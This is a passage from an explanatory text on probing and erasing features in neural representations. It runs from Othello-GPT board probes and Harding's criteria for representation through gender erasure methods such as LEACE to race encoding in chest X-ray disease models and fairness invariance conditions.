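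Names other than "mine" and "yours" can also be useful. Nanda and colleagues could also read which discs the latest move had flipped, which is the difference between one board and the next. The linear probes used 192 separate directions, three for each square. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) replaced these with one vector for each square, one for each possible content, and a rule for combining them. This probe was also about 99% accurate, and its parameters were enough to reconstruct the linear probes. The same state can therefore be described as a list of facts about 64 squares or as a combination of places and contents.

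Two identical features can look unrelated. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one model on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with the square names scrambled. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no better than chance. After they rotated one set to fit the other, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions fitted in the same way. Someone who compared the directions without rotating them would conclude that the model had learned two unrelated boards.

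Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, and give an example from physics. The gravitational force between two objects depends on the square of the distance between them. A neuron whose value is the squared distance represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly. Which description seems natural depends on the calculation someone has in mind.

### Harding's criteria

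If several names fit the same state, researchers need a way to decide when the state represents a particular property. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for deciding this and a test for each.

- **Information:** the states carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe can predict the property well on new examples.
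- **Use:** the system uses that information for its task. The test is to make the property harder to read from a state, for every kind of decoder that the later layers might plausibly contain, while leaving other properties alone. The output should then get worse in the expected way.
- **Misrepresentation:** a state can be wrong about the property. The test is to correct a state that seems wrong and check whether the output improves in the expected way.

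Colour and "mine or yours" both meet the information criterion, since a nonlinear probe can recover colour. Colour fails if only linear probes are allowed, a restriction Harding also discusses on the grounds that later layers may read information linearly.

The interventions are strong evidence that the model uses the information about the board, because they replaced the information about a disc rather than obscuring it, and the model's predictions changed to fit the new board. The low error counts also suggest that the other squares were largely undisturbed. However, a single intervention cannot show which of the two labels the model uses. When Black is about to move, changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" also changes it from white to black, so both labels predict the same new legal moves.

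Harding accepts that it can be "genuinely indeterminate" which of two correlated properties a state represents. In the Othello model, other evidence favours "mine" and "yours". The same vector works on both players' turns, whereas a vector for "black" would have to reverse its sign after every move. The task doesn't require colour either, because the legal moves would be the same if every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player.

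The evidence that the model uses its board representation also has limits. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the model often determines the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. It may have a shortcut when few squares are empty, although changing the board representation still changed its predictions in these positions. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a model trained on championship games. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of that model's moves with other legal ones, it went on to produce mostly invalid games. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had read about 90% of squares correctly from their own championship model, so a readable board does not guarantee that a model will follow the rules in unfamiliar games.

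The interventions show that the model's internal state can misrepresent the board. After the change, the model predicts moves that are legal on the false board, even if they are illegal in the real game. Harding's test requires the reverse: finding a state that is wrong without any interference and repairing it. Late positions would be a good place to look for one. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability the model gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58, and Nanda and colleagues' probes also become less accurate towards the end. But if the model is using a shortcut by then, correcting its representation of the board may not correct its predicted moves.

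Philosophers disagree about whether this third criterion is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success or failure on their own. *Use and usability* (2026) keeps a version that depends on which formats count as usable. If only linearly decodable information is usable, the errors of the best possible linear decoder can count as misrepresentations. By that standard, the Othello model misrepresents the colour of at least a fifth of the squares but represents "mine" and "yours" almost perfectly, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between colour and "mine" or "yours".

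### Which race did the probe find?

The Othello labels are two names for the same information, since the rule C = R × T converts one into the other. But "race" can refer to an applicant's self-reported race, the race in an official record or the race that a statistical method assigns to her. These can differ, and no similar rule converts one into another.

The race in a patient's hospital record can differ from the race the patient reports. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* compared records with the answers of 117 patients at one medical centre and found that race differed for 13% of them. Some records contain a clerk's guess from a patient's appearance, according to *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* (2026). It cites a study in which only 70.9% of the people who described themselves as Black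 were recorded as Black, while 98.8% of everyone else were correctly recorded as not Black.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients describe themselves as Black. With these error rates, the hospital's records list about 142 of them as Black, along with about 10 of the other 800 patients. A probe that reproduces the records perfectly misses 58 people who call themselves Black. A probe that perfectly predicts how patients describe themselves would appear wrong about 68 patients if the auditor scored it against the records. Liu and colleagues trained their probes of hospital notes on recorded race, so their results concern that label.

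The errors also differ between groups. *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* cites a comparison in which two sources of veterans' data agreed on race for over 90% of African Americans and European Americans but only 23% of Native Americans. A probe trained on one of those sources could score well overall but still poorly predict how the other classifies Native Americans. Different labels can also change the measured gap between groups. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* found that misclassification in Florida appeared to make hospitals' measured rates of severe maternal illness too low, especially for Hispanic patients.

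Lenders that don't collect race can estimate it from surnames and addresses. If the credit model receives both fields and its hidden state preserves them, the state determines the estimate exactly, even for applicants whose estimate is wrong. A probe could therefore predict estimated race with 100% accuracy but predict the race applicants report for themselves much less accurately. The perfect score would mainly show that the auditor computed the labels from the model's inputs.

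A probe's failure can also mislead, even when the labels are correct. Suppose a lender's past decisions depended partly on whether the applicant and the loan officer belonged to the same racial group. A model trained on those decisions might learn one feature for "same group as the officer" and another for the officer's group. If there are two equally common groups and the lender assigns officers at random, a linear probe for the applicant's race will do no better than guessing. Yet the two features together determine the applicant's race, just as "mine or yours" and the turn determine a disc's colour.

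The auditor could find it by training a separate linear probe for each group of officers, as Nanda did with odd and even moves, but only if she thought to divide the files that way. With a nonlinear probe, she could find it without dividing them, as Li and colleagues found colour before anyone had thought of "mine" and "yours". She would then need controls to check that the probe was not itself computing race from the other information in the state.

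## Removing gender from representations of biographies

An auditor who finds race encoded in a credit model's internal numbers may ask the lender to remove it. Researchers call this erasure, which means changing a representation so that a specified kind of predictor can no longer predict a feature from it, while keeping as much of the other information as possible. One standard test is to remove gender from representations of short biographies.

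*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected 397,340 biographies from the web, covering 28 occupations. The first sentence of each names the occupation, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and a classifier has to predict it from the rest of the text. The pronouns show whether the writer describes the person as a man or a woman.

Classifiers can still predict gender from a biography after the words that state it are deleted. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr", then trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. They used equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, so guessing would be right half the time. A classifier that used only which words appeared was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%. The remaining clues included "women", "husband" and "mother". So many words were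 correlated with gender that deleting them all was not feasible. Similarly, if a lender deletes the race field but keeps the neighbourhood code, the code can still reveal race.

They also tested whether their occupation classifiers used explicit gender words. When they removed first names and swapped "he" with "she", "his" with "her" and so on, between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. This test can't detect whether the classifiers used "husband" or "mother", which they left unchanged.

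### Nullspace projection

An engineer can leave the text unchanged and edit the vector that a language model computes from it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues did this in *Null It Out* (2020), using iterative nullspace projection.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender. It gives each vector x a score w·x, a weighted sum of the vector's entries.
2. Subtract from each vector its component along w, so that x becomes x − (w·x / w·w)w. The weighted sum is now zero for every biography, and the classifier can no longer tell them apart. (The nullspace of w is the set of vectors with a weighted sum of zero.)
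3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

One round is rarely enough, because many weighted sums can predict gender to some extent. For BERT's 768-entry vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers, one after another. Accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

Their most detailed test of gender itself used vectors for single words, half of them closer to "he" and half closer to "she". A linear classifier separated the two halves perfectly at first, but after 35 rounds of removal it was right 49.3% of the time. A neural network with one hidden layer was still right 85.0% of the time. A different kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance on the same vectors, so an auditor who used only that one would have concluded that gender was gone.

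### LEACE

Researchers using nullspace projection find by trial when to stop. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived the exact condition the final vectors must meet. They call a feature linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if the average loss of two outputs is never lower than the loss of their average. Log loss and squared error are convex.

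They prove that gender is linearly guarded if and only if the biographies of men and women have the same average vector. This is equivalent to every entry of the vector having zero covariance with gender.

If the average vectors for women and men are equal, no linear predictor of gender does better than a constant. A linear predictor's average output for women is the same as its output for the women's average vector, and likewise for men. Because the loss is convex, the predictor would do at least as well if it gave every woman the women's average output and every man the men's average output. When the average vectors are equal, these two outputs are equal too, so the resulting predictor is a constant. If the average vectors differ, a linear predictor can achieve a lower log loss than the best constant by putting a small weight on the direction of the difference.

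LEACE edits each vector to meet this condition, using the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that is correlated with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE then subtracts the result from the original vector. Of all the edits of the form "multiply by a matrix and add a constant" that guard gender, this one moves the vectors least, measured by average squared distance.

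With only two groups, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − s(x)d,

where d is the women's average vector minus the men's. The number s(x) is a linear regression's prediction of gender, scaled to average zero overall and to be 1 higher on average for women than for men. The subtraction therefore moves the women's average by exactly d relative to the men's, which closes the gap.

An invented example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose surgeons and nurses are equally common, half of each are women, and each biography has one of four vectors.

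| | Original | One round of nullspace projection | Two rounds | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, surgeon | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Man, surgeon | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Woman, nurse | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Man, nurse | (−2, −1) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The first entry minus the second is 1 for women and −1 for men, so the first classifier uses that difference. After the first round removes it, a cut-off at 1 still gets gender right 75% of the time. The second round removes the only remaining direction, and with it the information about occupation. LEACE subtracts (1, 0) from the women's vectors and adds it to the men's, which hides gender completely and leaves the occupations far apart.

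After LEACE was applied to BERT's vectors for the real biographies, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, while accuracy on occupation fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. LEACE also roughly halved the gap between men and women in how often the classifier predicted their occupations correctly.

### Recovery after erasure

Two groups can have the same average representation and still be distinguishable. Suppose the representation is a single number, with one group split evenly between −1 and +1 and the other between −3 and +3. Both averages are zero, so LEACE would change nothing. A logistic regression cannot achieve a lower log loss than a constant prediction, which has a loss of 1 bit. But a rule that assigns everyone above 2 to the second group is right 75% of the time, and a rule based on the absolute value is always right.

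The cut-off at 2 is a linear rule, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A wrong answer counts the same however confident it was. A logistic regression with the score x − 2 makes the same decisions, but it gives people at −3 less than a 1% chance of belonging to their own group. Its average loss is about 2.05 bits, twice that of the constant. An auditor should therefore consider that some linear rules may do better than chance even when a representation is described as "linearly guarded".

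Gender almost certainly remains present in real vectors after LEACE. The method removes one direction out of 768, so two biographies end up with the same vector only if their original vectors differed along that direction alone. If all the edited vectors stay distinct, they still determine everything that the originals did, as in the injectivity results for language models.

A model's predictions can also reveal the removed feature. *Log-linear Guardedness and Its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a linear classifier with two classes cannot reveal a guarded feature, but one with more classes sometimes can. With the numbers above, suppose a classifier scores three occupations as x, −x and 2, and predicts the one with the highest score. It predicts the first occupation for people at +3, the second for people at −3, and the third for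 people at −1 or +1. Each score is linear, but the predicted occupation shows exactly which group a person belongs to, and a classifier for 28 occupations has many more ways to reveal this.

Engineers can also try to remove a feature while they train the model. In adversarial training, one network learns to predict the feature from the representation, while the main network learns to make those predictions fail. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested this on tweets. Even when the predicting network failed, new classifiers of the same design could often still recover the demographic attribute. The first network's failure showed only that it had not found the information while the representation kept changing during training. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with race in hospital notes, where more training restored some of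 the lost accuracy.

Some edits can be undone. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, tested a method that shifts and rescales a language model's states to make its output less toxic. Probes trained on the original states classified prompts as toxic or not with 86.8% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell to 71.3% on the edited states, but rose to 84.9% after Simai and colleagues reversed the edit. Anyone who knows an invertible edit can reverse it, so publishing the method removes the protection.

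### Nonlinear erasure

To prevent any predictor from recovering gender, an eraser has to give men and women the same distribution of vectors, not just the same average. As *MUtE* (2026) points out, mapping every input to the same vector easily does this, but it also removes all other information. The difficulty is removing gender while keeping information about occupation.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, first tested earlier methods meant to stop nonlinear predictors. Even after the best of these methods was applied to BERT's vectors for the biographies, predictors identified gender with accuracy 8 percentage points higher than always guessing the larger group would give, and 14 points higher when BERT had been fine-tuned to predict occupations. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a network in several rounds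 to reduce a measure of dependence between its output and gender. The measure compares smooth nonlinear functions of the two and, for a suitable choice of functions, is zero only if they are independent.

Simai and colleagues used the same measure but a simpler way of keeping the other information. An encoder turns the original vector into 512 numbers, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the vector from those numbers and the person's gender. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the 512 numbers don't need to contain it, and training penalises any gender information they do contain.

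| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Occupation accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | about 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

The ranges cover versions of Obliviator with and without access to the occupation labels. Always guessing "man" would be right 53.7% of the time, so gender is nearly hidden in the first three rows but clearly not in the last. The probes were networks with five hidden layers, and Simai and colleagues counted the most successful of three attempts, which is a much harder test than a logistic regression. But they also reported the best of five training runs, which probably makes the trade-off look a little better than a user should expect.

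In 2023, Belrose and colleagues conjectured that nobody could protect a feature from every nonlinear predictor without damaging the rest of the representation, unless they knew in detail how the data were generated. They reasoned that a representation could hold the feature in encrypted form, so an erasure method would have to remove information it could not detect. The newer results don't refute this, because they show only that particular probes failed.

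### The cost of perfect erasure

How much must an eraser destroy? *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on what can survive. Let X be the original vector, C the person's gender and Z the edited vector, computed from X alone. Then

I(X;Z) = I(C;Z) + I(X;Z|C).

Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second is at most H(X|C), the uncertainty about the vector that remains once gender is known. If the vector determines gender, H(X|C) is H(X) minus the information about gender, which is at most 1 bit for two groups. In principle, perfect erasure could therefore remove only 1 bit of the information in a biography.

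A fixed rule may fall far short of this limit. Suppose that women's biographies produce two equally common vectors and men's produce three others, also equally common. The rule has to give each output to the same share of both groups. That share can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 for women and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for men, so the rule must give everyone the same output. A rule that adds randomness can do better.

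Simai and colleagues proved that their method reaches the limit if the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and the 512 numbers are independent of gender. Training does not guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that everything else in the biography is independent of gender. That is false here, since only 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data are women.

Because of this correlation, erasing gender can also make occupation harder to predict, which a count of bits in the whole vector does not show. Suppose that surgeons and nurses are equally common, that 85% of nurses are women and 85% of surgeons are men, and that a classifier identifies every occupation correctly before erasure. After perfect erasure, the classifier must label the same share of women and men as nurses. If that share is half, it mislabels at least 35% of the women, because 85% of them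 are nurses, and at least 35% of the men, because only 15% of them are. No other share gives a lower total error, so the classifier's accuracy is at most 65%.

Akbari and colleagues found that erasure lowered performance less in some language models than in others, and suggested that the loss reflects how a model mixes gender with occupation and "not necessarily an inherent real-world link". The differences between models support this. But in the example, even a perfect model would lose 35 points because of the gender makeup of nurses.

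An engineer could settle for hiding gender only among people with the same occupation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflicts with linear guardedness over the whole population. Suppose that male and female nurses have the same average vector, N, and that male and female surgeons have the same average vector, S. The women's overall average is then 0.85N + 0.15S and the men's is 0.15N + 0.85S. These differ by 0.7(N − S), which is zero only if N = S, in which case occupation is linearly guarded too. So if LEACE equalises the overall averages but leaves any difference between the occupations' averages, gender must remain linearly readable among the nurses, the surgeons or both.

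After using LEACE on embeddings of face photographs, He and colleagues found such leaks in all four image models they tested. Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed the risk and trained each of their 300 classifiers on a single randomly chosen occupation to reduce it.

A lender would face the same choice if race were correlated with the ability to repay. Hiding race among all applicants would destroy some of the information about repayment. Hiding it only among applicants who are equally likely to repay would preserve that information, but anyone who saw the risk estimate could still infer something about race.

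### Removal as a test of use

Removing a feature can also help to show whether a model uses it. Harding's test for use erases the feature from a layer and measures how much worse the model performs. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) named this *Amnesic Probing*. They used nullspace projection to remove features such as part of speech from BERT, and found that how well a probe could read a feature poorly predicted how much removing it hurt the model's performance.

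Part of the harm may come from the removal method. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that nullspace projection also damages features unrelated to the target. Each projection shortens the vectors, as *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes, and enough projections reduce them to zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds of nullspace projection with a single projection that removes the difference between the groups' averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the relations between other words less.

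Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with both nullspace projection and LEACE. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 directions from BERT and still left part of speech readable, whereas LEACE removed 17. Nullspace projection damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6. LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Linear probes decoded part of speech best from earlier layers, so with LEACE, too, the layers where part of speech is easiest to decode differ from those where BERT uses it most, but LEACE places that use in later layers than nullspace projection does.

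They then removed part of speech from every layer of several larger models. Llama 7B normally needs 0.69 bits to predict each byte of text, and removing randomly chosen directions didn't change that. LEACE raised it to 1.73 bits. A similar method that ignores correlations between the vector's entries raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 bits needed when predicting each token from its frequency alone. Belrose and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on part of speech, and that the second method would have exaggerated this reliance.

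Even LEACE removes whatever is linearly correlated with its target. If the representation in the example of nurses and surgeons is a single number, +1 for a nurse and −1 for a surgeon, a classifier can use it to get every occupation right without any other information about gender. But the average is 0.7 for women and −0.7 for men, and LEACE can make these averages equal only by setting everyone's number to zero. Accuracy then falls from 100% to 50%, and the test appears to show that the classifier depended entirely on gender.

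The test can also miss a model's use of gender. If one group has values of ±1 and the other has values of ±3, LEACE leaves every number unchanged, so the model's output cannot change either. A later layer that computes the absolute value could still base every decision on which group a person belongs to.

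## Race in chest X-ray models: encoded or used

Radiologists generally assumed that they could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks that could. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns from biographies, a classifier could still predict gender from words such as "husband". Nobody has found an equally simple explanation for how networks predict race from medical images.

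They used three datasets of chest X-rays, three of chest CT scans, and one each of mammograms, hand X-rays and neck X-rays. They took patients' self-reported race as the correct answer and measured success by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For Black patients, this is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen patient of another race, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For Asian, Black and White patients, the AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 on new chest X-rays from the dataset used for training and 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from other hospitals. The highest AUCs were 0.96 for CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

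Gichoya and colleagues then tested whether the networks were detecting some other trait that differs between racial groups. They trained models to predict race from the suspected traits alone, and none did nearly as well as the networks.

| What the predictor received | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |

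Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove differences in bone density, left the AUC for Black patients at 0.94 or higher. In most cases a network did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. The networks still recognised race after a filter removed broad shapes and kept fine texture, even in images that the radiologists on the team could not identify as X-rays. Performance fell more on noisy images, where AUC was between 0.74 and 0.80, and on blurred ones, where it was between 0.64 and 0.72.

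When the researchers trained a network on data in which diseases were equally common in each group, its AUC was only 0.75. This fits less well with the claim that disease explains little, though balancing the data may have left the network fewer images to learn from. Later studies suggest that how hospitals take the images also matters. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that the patient's position relative to the X-ray machine contributes a great deal, and that a count of how many pixels have each brightness is enough to predict race. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race less accurately than age or sex, did not generalise well to another institution, and seemed to rely on other traits that differ between racial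 groups.

Gichoya and colleagues warned of "an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging". They were concerned partly because *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had found that disease classifiers were more likely to label ill patients from under-served groups as healthy. But Gichoya and colleagues had trained their networks to recognise race, so their results show that race can be decoded from the images, but not whether a network trained to detect disease uses it.

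### Three tests of a disease model

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) studied that question with two public collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from Boston. They trained networks to detect 14 conditions and focused on two of the labels, "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) and "no finding".

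Glocker and colleagues began with a transfer test that Gichoya and colleagues had also used. The test freezes a trained disease network and replaces its last layer with a new one trained to predict race, so it is a linear probe of the network's final representation. Glocker and colleagues also ran it on networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays of different racial groups.

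| What the frozen network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

On CheXpert, features from a network trained on photographs of animals and objects predicted race with about the same AUC as features from the disease network. The disease network's score is therefore no evidence that it learned to recognise race by learning to detect disease.

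Glocker and colleagues next examined error rates using a single threshold for everyone, set so that 20% of all patients who had a finding would wrongly get "no finding". The error rate for Black patients was 23% on CheXpert and 25% on MIMIC-CXR. But the Black patients were also younger on average and had different rates of disease, so they drew new test sets with equal numbers from each racial group and similar ages and disease rates across groups. The error rates for Black patients fell to 20% and 21%, so most of the gap had come from the makeup of the original test sets.

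The gap for pleural effusion remained after resampling. The model detected 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in White patients on the original CheXpert test set, and 72% and 78% on the resampled one. Black patients also had fewer false alarms, so the model was generally giving them lower scores. A model that used race could produce this pattern, because effusion was less common among Black patients in the training data (33%, compared with 41% of White patients), and lowering their scores would make its predictions fit those data better. Errors in the labels could also produce it. Glocker and colleagues thought such errors were likely to contribute to gaps between groups, and resampling cannot correct them.

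Glocker and colleagues also used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the network's 1,024 internal numbers varied most. The main direction separated patients with effusion from those with no finding, and the plots showed no obvious pattern by race. They then trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. In that network, sex varied mostly along the first direction, disease along the second, and race along the third and fourth. This separation doesn't show that the disease predictions ignored race, because the method makes its directions perpendicular and a disease classifier can combine several of them. The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but warned that their plots could miss weak links.

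### Evidence for shortcuts

A shortcut is a correlation in the training data that has no clinical basis but helps a model predict the right answer. The case for worrying about encoded race is that a network tends to use any information that is easy to read and lowers its training loss. If one group has less recorded effusion at the training hospital, recognising that group helps the network predict effusion. The correlation might reflect who gets referred to that hospital or whose illness its doctors miss, and it might differ at another hospital.

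*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposed testing whether a model uses an attribute it encodes by measuring whether models that encode the attribute more strongly also have larger gaps between groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, measured this in 3,456 models they trained on MIMIC-CXR with different diseases, attributes, training methods and settings. For effusion and race, the correlation between how well a probe could predict race and the gap in missed diagnoses was 0.71. The corresponding correlation for "no finding" and age was 0.82.

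Yang and colleagues narrowed these gaps at the training hospital in Boston, often with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. On average, choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the attribute led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the training methods they compared, adversarial training led to the smallest gaps at new hospitals.

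This is the best evidence that reducing encoding helps, but it has two weaknesses. First, the correlation is across models, and a training setting that makes a network encode more about age or race may widen the gap for some other reason. Yang and colleagues note that a model can encode an attribute without using it. Second, CheXpert was the only outside dataset that recorded race, so the evidence about race at new hospitals comes from one hospital.

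Other researchers have been quicker to infer that encoding race causes bias. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* examined models that outline the heart in MRI scans and work less well for some racial groups. A probe could read race from the models' representations, and the paper calls this encoding "a likely cause" of the bias. Glocker and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that inference, because race could be read just as readily from their network trained on photographs, which had learned nothing about medicine.

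### Removing race, and moving the threshold

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether linear disease classifiers use patient attributes. They used six image models to produce representations of 230,697 X-rays that none of the models had been trained on. They then subtracted the part of the representations that a linear regression could predict from a given attribute, retrained the disease classifier and measured how far its AUC fell.

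| Attribute | AUC for reading the attribute | Average fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder for a probe to read than race, but removing heart failure reduced the model's performance twelve times as much. The strength of an attribute's association with a disease in the hospital's records explained about half of the variation in these drops. How easily a probe could read the attribute predicted them much less well.

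These figures show that race added little to the classifiers' accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that race had no effect on the scores. A classifier could lower every Black patient's score slightly, enough to move some of them below the threshold for a diagnosis, and its overall AUC would hardly change. The edit also removed only linear information about race, and a small neural network could still predict race from the edited representations with an AUC of 0.91.

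Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, directly examined what happens at the threshold. They trained 117 disease classifiers on features from nine public image models and compared racial groups separately within the Stanford and Boston data. No classifier differed significantly between races at either hospital in how well it ranked ill patients above healthy ones. (Kim and colleagues reported an average gap of 0.069 between racial groups on a similar measure, but as Lotfinia and colleagues point out, the best and worst of several groups will always differ somewhat by chance.) But false alarm rates differed significantly by race for 107 of the classifiers at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 healthy X-rays, and for 54 at the other, typically by 6.

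The same pattern appeared in 299 other classifiers, including some whose image model had random weights, so the gap does not depend on what the image model learned. The classifiers may still have used race. If a classifier subtracted the same amount from every Black patient's score, the ranking within each group would stay the same, and only the error rates at the shared threshold would change. Classifiers whose image model had random weights could also have used race, since Glocker and colleagues could predict race from a random network with an AUC of about 0.7.

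Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. A hospital that then sets a different threshold for each race narrows the gap by using race explicitly.

Patients whose demographics are strongly encoded do not seem to be more at risk of a privacy leak either. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that, within each of three image models, how strongly a CheXpert patient's demographics were encoded was essentially unrelated to that patient's vulnerability to a leak.

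### Two kinds of invariance

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a hospital still wants to remove race from its model's representation, the result depends on which of two conditions it aims for. Let Z be the representation, A the patient's group and Y the true outcome, such as whether the patient is ill.

Marginal invariance requires Z to have the same distribution in every group:

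P(Z | A) = P(Z).

This is the same as zero mutual information between the representation and the group. Class-conditional invariance requires the distribution to be the same only among people with the same outcome:

P(Z | Y, A) = P(Z | Y).

The representations of ill patients must then have the same distribution in every racial group, and so must those of healthy patients. A group with more illness may still have more of the representations typical of illness.

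If the model makes its decision from Z alone and uses the same rule for everyone, each condition guarantees a well-known standard of fairness. Under marginal invariance, Z has the same distribution in every group, so the model flags the same share of each group, which is called demographic parity. Under class-conditional invariance, Z has the same distribution across groups among ill patients, and also among healthy patients. The model therefore satisfies equalized odds, meaning that it flags the same share of ill patients in every group and the same share of healthy patients in every group.

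Demographic parity has a price when one group has more disease. Suppose that 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 are ill, and write π₁ and π₀ for these rates. Let e₁ and e₀ be the shares of each group that the model classifies wrongly. Parikh and colleagues use a known result that any model with demographic parity satisfies

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|,

which is 20 percentage points here. To see why, let q be the share that the model flags in both groups. In a group where 30% are ill, a model that flags only 10% must miss at least 20% of the group. In general, e₁ is at least the distance from q to 30%, and e₀ is at least the distance from q to 10%. Those two distances add up to at least 20 points wherever q is.

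| Flagged in both groups | Least possible error, group 1 | Least possible error, group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 0% | 20% |

The same limit holds in the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, since the two 35% error rates add up to the 70-point difference between women and men.

The middle row of the table also shows how demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds. Out of 100 people in group 1, the best possible model flags 20 of the 30 who are ill and none who are healthy. Out of 100 in group 0, it flags all 10 who are ill and 10 of the 90 who are healthy. An ill patient's chance of detection is therefore 67% in group 1 and 100% in group 0.

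Class-conditional invariance avoids this, since a perfect test for the disease satisfies it. But when an imperfect test satisfies it, the same result implies a different risk of disease in each group. If the test detects 80% of ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones, a positive result means a 63% chance of disease in group 1 but only 31% in group 0. Scores are called calibrated when the same score means the same risk in every group, and Parikh and colleagues show that both kinds of invariance generally conflict with calibration when disease rates differ. Class-conditional invariance can also hide severity. If ill patients in one group tend to be sicker, matching the two distributions gives the same representation to patients whose disease is not equally advanced.

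### What happened when researchers enforced them

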